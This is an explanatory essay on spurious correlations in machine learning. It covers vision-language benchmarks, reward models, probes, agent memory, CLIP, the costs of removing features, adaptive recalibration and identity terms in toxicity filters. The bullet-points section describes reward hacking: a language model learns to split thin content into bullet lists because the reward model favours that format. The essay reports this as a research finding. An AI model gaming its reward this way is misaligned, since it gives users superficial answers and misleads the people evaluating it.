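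For each suspected correlation, GPT-4o wrote two scene descriptions with the same correct answer, only one of which included the suspected feature. If the question is about the weather, for example, both scenes might be sunny, but only one has someone holding an umbrella. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, produced ten images from each description, and people checked them. A correlation stayed in the benchmark if the feature lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by at least 30 points. The final set has 124 correlations, each with the original image and ten synthetic images that contain the misleading feature.

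With ten images per description, 30 points is a difference of three images. A model that got each image right half the time, with or without the feature, would show a drop this large about 13% of the time by chance. If three such models made independent mistakes, at least one would show such a drop about 35% of the time. People had already reviewed the candidates, and many models are more consistent than this, but some of the 124 may have passed by luck.

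The researchers had GPT-4.5 sort the correlations into six categories and checked the results. In the largest category, 37.1% of cases, whatever stands out most in the picture misleads the model. Another 33.1% involve objects that often appear together, as when a model wrongly identifies someone walking with ski poles as skiing. The other four categories are misleading backgrounds, materials or textures, spatial relationships, and resemblance, such as mistaking a mannequin for a person.

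The last example fits the idea of a spurious feature only loosely. If core features are those that belong to the object, a human shape is core for "person", and the mannequin shows only that the shape isn't enough to identify one. Agarwal and colleagues would probably have called this a confusion between similar objects.

### What the models got wrong, and what training changed

The researchers tested 15 models from 2025 or earlier. For comparison, they also used random questions from the original benchmarks.

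| Model | Original images | Synthetic images with the feature | Random questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4% | 37.4% | 78.8% |
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| o4-mini | 33.1% | 51.5% | 82.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 37.9% | 42.4% | 77.6% |
| Guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

All 15 models did worse than guessing on the original images, but the researchers chose those images because GPT-4o had failed on them. GPT-4o's score was therefore bound to be low, and other models may make similar mistakes. The synthetic images are a somewhat fairer test. The random questions are a poor control because they may be easier for other reasons. The matching images without the feature would have been a better control.

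Warning the models about spurious features helped, raising GPT-4o's accuracy on the original images from 16.1% to 41.9%, compared with 25.0% when the prompt only asked it to think step by step.

The researchers also fine-tuned two models on some of the correlations and tested them on others. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged over five ways of splitting the correlations.

| Fine-tuning data | Original images, unseen correlations | Random questions |
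|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| Original images | 45.6% | 81.4% |
| Synthetic images with the feature | 78.4% | 67.2% |
| Synthetic images and random questions | 64.8% | 74.5% |

Training on some correlations therefore helped a great deal with unseen ones, and the improvement carried over from synthetic images to real photographs. The other model, Llama 3.2 11B, improved from 41.6% to 80.0%, but its score on random questions fell from 73.4% to 56.8%.

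The researchers suggest that the models learned a general skill of attending to the whole scene, and that they had relied on shortcuts for some of their ordinary performance. The models may instead have learned a new shortcut, which is to avoid the obvious answer. This rule would work on the synthetic training images, where the most obvious cue always points to a wrong answer. It would also help with unseen correlations and do badly on random questions, where the obvious answer is usually right. Telling these explanations apart would require testing the fine-tuned models on images where the prominent feature supports the correct answer.

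In effect, SpuriVerse uses an intervention criterion with an added condition about performance. A feature counts as spurious if adding it to a scene leaves the correct answer unchanged but makes at least one model less accurate. A feature that reduced none of the three models' accuracy would therefore be left out, however irrelevant it was. GPT-4o and two annotators decide which features to test. The paper describes its target in terms closer to a generalisability criterion, as dominant correlations that may be relevant but aren't reliable in general.

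### Bullet points and the quality of an answer

Developers often train a language model using a reward model that scores its answers. The reward model usually learns from people's choices between pairs of answers, and the language model then learns to write answers that score highly. If people tended to choose longer answers or answers with bullet points, the reward model may reward length or bullet points even when they don't make an answer better.

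*CARMO* (Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a student who asks a language model for an analysis of Napoleon's influence on modern Europe. The student needs a deeper argument for an essay, but the model has learned to produce lists and replies with a superficial outline.

A language model can produce the feature its reward model relies on, such as bullet points, whereas a bird classifier that relies on water has no effect on where ducks live. Perhaps lists originally went with good answers because people with several points to make often used them. Once a language model learns to break one thin point into five bullets, a list no longer indicates a thorough answer. Training against the reward can therefore destroy the correlation that the reward model learned, and developers call the result *reward hacking*.

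Gupta and colleagues define relevant and spurious qualities by their covariance with R, the true quality of an answer. A quality c is relevant if |Cov(c, R)| ≥ δ, and spurious if |Cov(c, R)| ≤ ε, for some positive δ and some small positive ε. They add that a spurious quality may have correlated with R in training but later stopped.

This definition depends heavily on which questions we include. Suppose half of all answers are good (R = 1) and half are bad (R = 0). For practical instructions, 80% of good answers and 40% of bad ones use a list, so the covariance is 0.40 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.10. For essays, 30% of good answers and 30% of bad ones use a list, so the covariance is zero. In an equal mix of instructions and essays, it is 0.05. Changing the mix of questions could therefore make lists relevant, spurious or neither, even though the individual answers stay the same. For the same reason,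 water would be relevant in the original Waterbirds training data and spurious in the balanced test set.

The definition also assumes that we know R, but developers have only people's ratings. A preference for lists or short answers can be reasonable, because the format is sometimes part of what makes an answer good. Numbered steps help someone following a recipe, and someone who asks when a shop closes wants a short answer. A record of which answer a person chose doesn't show whether they found the list easier to follow or just thought it looked thorough.

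*CARMO* addresses this by having a language model write new criteria for each question, such as depth of explanation or conciseness. A model then scores the answer on each criterion, and the total is

S = Σ βⱼ · sⱼ,

where sⱼ is the score on criterion j and βⱼ is its weight. Brevity can then count in favour of one answer and be irrelevant to another, which seems more sensible than always penalising or rewarding it. The language model that writes the criteria decides what is relevant. In one version, smaller models learn to imitate GPT-4's criteria and scores, and would presumably copy its mistakes as well.

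Gupta and colleagues support the method with a theorem, but unlike the Napoleon example, it gives no reason to prefer criteria that change with the question. The theorem is that for any finite set of criteria, there is some possible true reward that no weighted sum of them predicts better than a constant would. They conclude that fixed criteria aren't enough. But the theorem also applies to *CARMO*'s own total score, because it allows a criterion to depend on both the question and the answer, as that score does. Some possible true reward is therefore uncorrelated with *CARMO*'s score too.

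The method improved results on RewardBench, a test of reward models, by 2.1%. Gupta and colleagues also used the reward model's scores to train a version of Mistral 7B, which won 21.1% of comparisons with another model's answers, or 22.5% after an adjustment for length. The adjustment didn't lower the win rate, so the trained model probably didn't win mainly by writing more. These overall scores don't measure how much the reward model still favours lists.

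Measuring a reward model's preference for a format requires changing the format of an answer while keeping its content, for instance by rewriting the answer twice, as in *RATE*. Such a test can show that the model favours lists, but someone still has to decide which questions should be answered with a list.

### Probes that find a horse without horses

Researchers also use the distinction when looking for concepts inside a network. A *probe* is a simple classifier trained on a network's internal activations, for instance to detect whether an image contains a horse. If the probe is accurate, researchers often conclude that it has found the network's representation of horses.

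Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, show why this is risky. They call a feature spurious if it helps predict a concept but the concept doesn't causally require it. For each of 148 concepts, they trained an ordinary probe on a ResNet-50, then collected images that the probe wrongly classified as containing the concept. They trained a second probe to tell these false positives from other images without the concept, so the second probe for "horse" was trained on no images of horses.

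The ordinary probes were 81% accurate on average and the second probes were 74% accurate, where guessing would give 50%. The directions the two kinds of probe picked out in the network also had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 for the "sink" and "toilet" probes.

This is strong evidence that accuracy alone doesn't show what a probe has found, but weaker evidence that the probes relied on things like stables and fields. A cow photograph might fool a horse probe because a cow also has four legs and a long face. A horse can lose a leg, so those features aren't strictly necessary either, and the definition has the same problem Singla and Feizi had with a dog's limbs. The definition also differs from that of Joshi and colleagues, who call a feature spurious when it isn't *sufficient*. The word "not" in a contradiction is necessary but not sufficient, so it would be spurious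 only by their definition.

### Microwaves in an agent's memory

*The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) applies the distinction to AI agents that store records of past tasks and retrieve them later. It returns to a definition close to the statistician's, in which two variables are spuriously correlated if they are associated but no directed causal path connects them. The paper covers recorded and unrecorded common causes, as well as *collider bias*, where two unrelated variables become associated because both affect which cases are stored in memory.

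In one example, an agent has to heat an object and put it somewhere. This type of task causes the agent to retrieve memories that mention a microwave and also makes "go to the microwave" the correct action. The agent may then learn to go to the microwave whenever a memory mentions one. The memory affects what the agent does, so the claim that there is no causal path from memory to action makes sense only if "action" means the *correct* action.

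On a set of household tasks, one memory system raised a Qwen model's accuracy from 51.9% to 86.2%. On tests designed to trigger spurious patterns, it also raised the rate of spurious reasoning, from 10.6% to 52.7% when the common cause was recorded and from 7.3% to 77.4% when it was not. According to the paper, the system retrieves useful and misleading memories by the same kind of matching. Acting on a misleading memory can also create a new record that seems to confirm it.

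The researchers built their causal graphs from the order of events and from recorded information such as the type of task. The graphs therefore depend on what the agent's developers chose to record and on which connections the researchers allowed.

### Water in the word "waterbird"

Like other classifiers, CLIP is less accurate on Waterbirds when the background doesn't match the bird. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that it correctly classified 88.3% of waterbirds on water but 70.1% of those on land, and 99.1% of landbirds on land but 90.5% of those on water. An ordinary classifier is trained with an arbitrary number for each class, but CLIP can compare a photograph with the word "waterbird", which itself contains the word "water". If captions with that word usually accompany pictures of lakes, CLIP has probably learned to use the lakes as evidence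 of a waterbird.

*From Weights to Concepts* (2026) tries to remove the background from CLIP directly. Its method describes 4,096 components of the model in words, has GPT-5-mini rate from 1 to 5 how closely each description relates to backgrounds or locations, and switches off every component rated 3 or higher. This is reasonable for classifying the birds in Waterbirds. But if the method removed all the information about backgrounds, CLIP could no longer tell which of two photographs of the same duck matched the caption "a duck on a pond".

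## Whether a model should ignore every spurious feature

Removing background information from CLIP makes sense only if doing so improves the model. Khani and Liang (2020) found in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* that removing spurious features can make predictions worse, even under conditions that seem to favour removal. Many researchers nevertheless conclude that a model must not use a feature simply because it is spurious. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025), for example, holds that a classifier should discard features irrelevant to the label's broader category, however strongly they correlate with the label in training.

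### A feature that adds no information but still helps

Researchers already knew two reasons why removing a spurious feature might reduce accuracy. The core features may be noisy, as when a photograph is blurred and the background helps identify the object. Removing the spurious feature may also damage the core features. Stanford AI Lab's summary of the work shows a weightlifting photograph in which an attempt to remove information about gender also corrupted the weights and the bar.

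Khani and Liang excluded both reasons by assumption. In their model, an input has d core features z, which determine the target y exactly. The spurious feature s is also an exact function of z:

y = θ*·z and s = β*·z,

where θ* and β* are lists of weights. So s contains no information that z lacks, and a model can drop s without touching z. There are fewer training examples than core features, which means that many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly. Khani and Liang assume that training picks the set with the smallest sum of squares, as earlier research suggests gradient descent does.

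They compare a *core model*, which uses only z, with a *full model*, which uses z and s. They measure each model M in two ways:

Error(M) = E[ℓ(y, M(z, s))]

RobustError(M) = E[max over s′ of ℓ(y, M(z, s′))]

The first is the ordinary average loss on test data. The second is the average loss when s takes its worst possible value for each input and z stays the same. The two are equal for the core model, which does not use s.

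One of their examples has three core features, with y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃ and s = z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃. The only training point is z = (1, 0, 0), for which s = 1 and y = 2. The core model fits it by giving z₁ a weight of 2, whose square is 4. The full model can fit it by giving z₁ and s a weight of 1 each, and the squares of these weights add up to only 2. It therefore predicts z₁ + s.

| Test input z | Correct y | s | Core model (squared error) | Full model (squared error) |
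|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 0) | 2 | 2 | 0 (4) | 2 (0) |
| (0, 0, 1) | 2 | −2 | 0 (4) | −2 (16) |

The training example gives no information about z₂ or z₃, so the core model gives them zero weight. The full model uses s, which depends on both, so in effect it predicts 2z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃. Its weight on z₂ is correct, but its weight on z₃ has the wrong sign. Dropping s therefore raises the error on inputs that vary mainly in z₂ and lowers it on those that vary mainly in z₃. (The paper's prose swaps these two groups, but its weights give the results in the table.) If z₂ and z₃ vary independently around zero, dropping s raises the average error whenever the variance of z₂ is more than three times that of z₃.

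The general result has the same form. If w is the full model's weight on s, then

Error(full) − Error(core) = w²A − 2wB.

Here A is the average square of the part of s that the training data doesn't cover, and B is the average product of that part with the matching part of y. The full model does better when B has the same sign as w and w is not too large. Both A and B depend on the test data, so we can't predict which model will do better just from knowing that s is spurious. Khani and Liang prove that this is still true when the data is balanced so that s and y are unrelated, and when s and y depend on different core features.

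If s can take any value in the range that the core features allow, the core model always has the lower robust error. In the example, if z has a length of at most 1, s lies between −3 and 3. Setting s to −3 for the input (0, 1, 0) gives the full model a squared error of 25, while the core model's stays at 4. So the full model is better on this input if s keeps its usual relation to z, and much worse if that relation breaks.

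Removing one spurious feature can also increase a model's reliance on another. In a second example with two spurious features, the model gives each a weight of 2/3, and removing one raises the weight on the other to 1.

### Lipstick and earrings

Khani and Liang then trained small neural networks on CelebA to predict whether a celebrity was wearing lipstick, with earrings as the spurious feature. The full model received the photograph and a label for earrings, and the core model received only the photograph. Each had 1,000 labelled training examples.

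| Group | Share of data | Full model's accuracy | Core model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| Only lipstick | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Only earrings | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Everyone | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

Accuracy fell for people who fit the correlation and rose for everyone else, with a gain of nearly 26 points for the smallest group. A researcher who cares about worst-group accuracy would therefore call the removal a success, even though average accuracy fell by one point. When the researchers swapped the earring label at test time, the full model's accuracy fell to 66.7%, which is a strong reason not to rely on that label if it might be wrong.

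The experiment is a limited test of removing a feature, because the core model lost the label for earrings but could have learned to detect them from the photographs, where they are still visible. The networks were also small. On a dataset of paired digits, removing the feature lowered accuracy from 92.7% to 92.1%. This gap shrank as the researchers added training data, as we would expect if it came from directions that the training data had not covered.

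Unlabelled data can recover most of the lost accuracy. Khani and Liang used the full model to label 50,000 more photographs, then trained a second model on those predictions without giving it the earring label as an input. The second model's accuracy was 83.2% overall and 58.7% for people wearing only earrings. It benefited from the spurious feature indirectly, through the full model's predictions.

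### Relearning what a colour means

The spurious feature that Khani and Liang study adds no information about the target. In Coloured MNIST, where shape predicts the label only 75% of the time, colour does add information, but its relationship to the label changes between environments. In *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, Eastwood and colleagues (2023) argue that a model should keep such a feature and relearn how to use it in each new environment. Their method, *Stable Feature Boosting*, does this without labels from the new environment.

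The method first applies a model that uses only stable features, such as shape, to the new images. This gives each image a provisional label. The method then measures how colour relates to the provisional labels, and corrects for the fact that some of them are wrong:

p(y = 1 | colour) = [p(ŷ = 1 | colour) + ε₀ − 1] / (ε₀ + ε₁ − 1).

Here ŷ is the provisional label, and ε₀ and ε₁ are its accuracies for images whose true labels are 0 and 1. Suppose red used to indicate label 1, but in the new environment only 10% of red images have that label. If the provisional labels are based only on shape, they are right 75% of the time. Among red images, the share with provisional label 1 is then 0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 30%. The formula corrects this to (0.30 + 0.75 − 1)/0.5 = 10%, the true figure. The corrected figure shows that red now indicates label 0, and combining colour with shape can raise accuracy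 from 75% to 90%.

This works under three assumptions. The stable features must predict the label in the same way everywhere. They must also be informative in the new environment, though they can be only slightly better than chance if there is enough unlabelled data. Finally, the stable and unstable features must be independent of each other given the label and the environment. Eastwood and colleagues show why this last condition matters with an example of two coins, one stable and one unstable. In one world, the label is 1 only when both coins land heads. In another, it is 1 only when the stable coin lands heads and the unstable one lands tails. The stable coin has the same relation to the label in both worlds, so we can't use it to learn how the unstable coin relates to the label. A lake that hides a duck's feet would also violate the condition, because the background affects how much of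 the bird is visible.

On Coloured MNIST with the colours mostly reversed, ordinary training scored 27.9%, invariant risk minimisation 69.7% and Stable Feature Boosting 88.1%. A model trained on labelled images from the test environment scored 89.9%. Stable Feature Boosting also did well on artificial data that violated the independence condition, and Eastwood and colleagues don't fully understand why.

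The gains on more realistic images were smaller. On PACS, which contains photographs, art, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes, adapting to the new style added two to three points to the stable model's accuracy. On tissue images from five hospitals, all the methods performed about equally well once tuned. The method also requires a stable model whose probabilities are accurate, which Eastwood and colleagues consider perhaps its greatest practical challenge.

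Sun, Murphy and colleagues (2022) take a related approach in *Beyond Invariance*. They treat each combination of label and spurious attribute as a separate class, and use unlabelled test data to adjust for how common each combination has become. For Waterbirds, this would mean estimating the share of test images that show waterbirds on land. Unlike Stable Feature Boosting, their method requires labels for the spurious attribute.

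### When nobody knows that the correlation has changed

Both methods need a collection of unlabelled examples from the new environment, and someone has to notice that the environment is new. Neither condition may hold for a classifier that receives one photograph at a time from unknown sources. Until it adapts, its predictions will rely on the old relationship between colour and label.

A model that relies on a spurious feature can lose most of its accuracy when the feature's relationship to the label changes. When Eastwood and colleagues varied how often colour matched the label, the accuracy of an ordinarily trained model fell from 97.5% when colour always matched to 7.6% when it never did, while a model trained with invariant risk minimisation stayed between about 69% and 71%. Adapting the ordinary model by retraining it on its own predictions reduced its accuracy to zero when colour never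 matched, because it was learning from its own mistakes.

How much this matters depends on how likely the change is. Suppose a rule based on colour is right 85% of the time under the usual conditions and 10% of the time after a reversal, while a rule based on shape is always right 75% of the time. If q is the share of images that come after a reversal, colour has the higher average accuracy only while

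0.85(1 − q) + 0.10q > 0.75,

or q is below about 13%. Someone who is confident that reversals are rarer than this has a reason to use the colour. But the threshold would be lower if errors after the change were more costly, for example because they all affected patients at one hospital.

In practice, nobody knows q. Neuhaus and colleagues warn that harmful spurious features are hard to detect and can easily go unnoticed until a deployed classifier behaves unexpectedly. *Focus On This, Not That! Steering LLMs with Adaptive Feature Specification* (2024) adds that new spurious features can emerge after training, when the data shifts or a later stage of training introduces them. A developer can't prepare to recalibrate a feature that nobody has identified. These are good reasons for caution when a system will run unattended in unfamiliar places, but they are weaker when its owner controls the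 conditions and regularly checks the results. The reversal in Coloured MNIST doesn't show how often real correlations break, because the researchers built it into the dataset.

### A filter that learns whom people abuse

Using a spurious feature can be objectionable even if its correlation with the label never fails. Bell and Wang give the example of filters that detect toxic comments. Minority groups receive a great deal of online abuse, so comments that mention them are more likely to be abusive, and this correlation is stable. A filter that learns it will penalise people who mention those groups innocently, including members of the groups writing about themselves. They cite a 2021 study by Dias Oliva and colleagues, which found that detectors often gave high toxicity scores to neutral words such as "gay" and "lesbian".

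Even a filter with correct probabilities can delete harmless comments because they mention a certain group. Suppose 6% of abusive comments mention the group, compared with 1% of other comments. A mention then multiplies the odds of abuse by six, if it is otherwise unrelated to the rest of the wording. For a comment whose other words suggest a 20% chance of abuse, the mention raises the chance to 60%. A filter that removes everything above 50% will delete it, although four in ten such comments are harmless. Deleting it is the more accurate choice, but people who write about this group lose harmless comments that would have stayed up without the mention.

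We therefore can't decide whether the filter may use the mention by checking whether it is predictive, because the mention is a problem precisely when it is. Checking whether the correlation is stable doesn't help either, since a stable correlation means that the same people will keep losing their comments. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) describes race and gender as spurious when they correlate with the label in training but don't cause it. That description also fits many harmless clues, such as moonlight, which helps predict the tide.

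The intervention criterion comes closer. Replacing "gay" with "straight" in "I'm gay" should not make the comment more or less toxic, so the word is spurious there. But replacing "pizza" with "sushi" should not make a restaurant review more or less positive either, and few people would mind if a model used "pizza" as weak evidence of praise. The two cases differ in how the model's errors affect people. Identity terms are also not always spurious under this criterion, since Khani and Liang note that some comments are toxic with one term and not with another.

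The criterion behind the objection is harm to people. (Murali and colleagues and Neuhaus and colleagues also call some features "harmful", but they mean harmful to a model's predictions.) Applying this criterion takes more than checking whether a feature is sensitive. Bell and Wang point out that researchers call the link between gender and hair colour in CelebA spurious because gender is a protected attribute, though a model that uses the link is unlikely to do much harm. In a more serious case, Amazon's experimental tool for screening job applicants learned from CVs that came mostly from men and ranked women's CVs lower.

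Removing the feature can be harmful too. Khani and Liang replaced 17 identity terms with a neutral marker in a collection of Wikipedia comments. For comments containing "gay", the filter's accuracy rose by 19 points on harmless comments but fell by 40 on toxic ones. The filter was trained on only 500 labelled examples, and some of the labels were biased (one annotator had marked "username is gay" as toxic), so the exact figures may not apply to other filters. The trade-off is plausible, though, and it both helps and harms the same group, because the filter wrongly flags fewer harmless comments that mention them but misses much more of the abuse.

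As with the pneumonia detector, which error matters more depends on how people use the output. If the filter deletes comments automatically, it silences people whose innocent comments it flags, but if it only chooses which comments a moderator reads first, missing abuse may be the greater harm.

### Two questions about one feature

Whether a feature is core and whether a model may use it are therefore separate questions. The first is about what the label means, while the second also depends on where the model will run, whether anyone can recalibrate it, and who is harmed by its mistakes.

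Whether a feature is spurious doesn't determine whether a model should ignore it. Joshi and colleagues call "not" spurious because it isn't sufficient for a contradiction, but a model has to use it. Colour is spurious in Coloured MNIST, yet a model that can relearn what colour means does better by using it. An identity term can be part of what makes a particular comment abusive, but the owner of a filter might still forbid the filter from using it because of the effect on innocent comments.

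Whether a feature is part of an object and whether a model should ignore it are separate questions, but researchers often answer one and let readers assume an answer to the other. Singla and Feizi's workers answered the first when they decided that a lake was not part of an albatross. A study that finds lower accuracy after removing a feature provides evidence about the second, for one set of test data. Researchers who call a feature spurious should say which question they have answered, and if they conclude that a model must not use the feature, they should also say under what conditions.

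A classifier can reasonably use the water behind a waterbird in some settings, even though the water is not part of the bird. Suppose a nature reserve uses a classifier to count birds at one lake, and its staff check a sample of the photographs every month. The classifier may reasonably use the lake on foggy mornings, when the birds are hard to see. If the reserve gives the classifier to a farm where chickens wander down to the pond, the classifier should stop using the water, at least until someone has checked how well water predicts waterbirds there.
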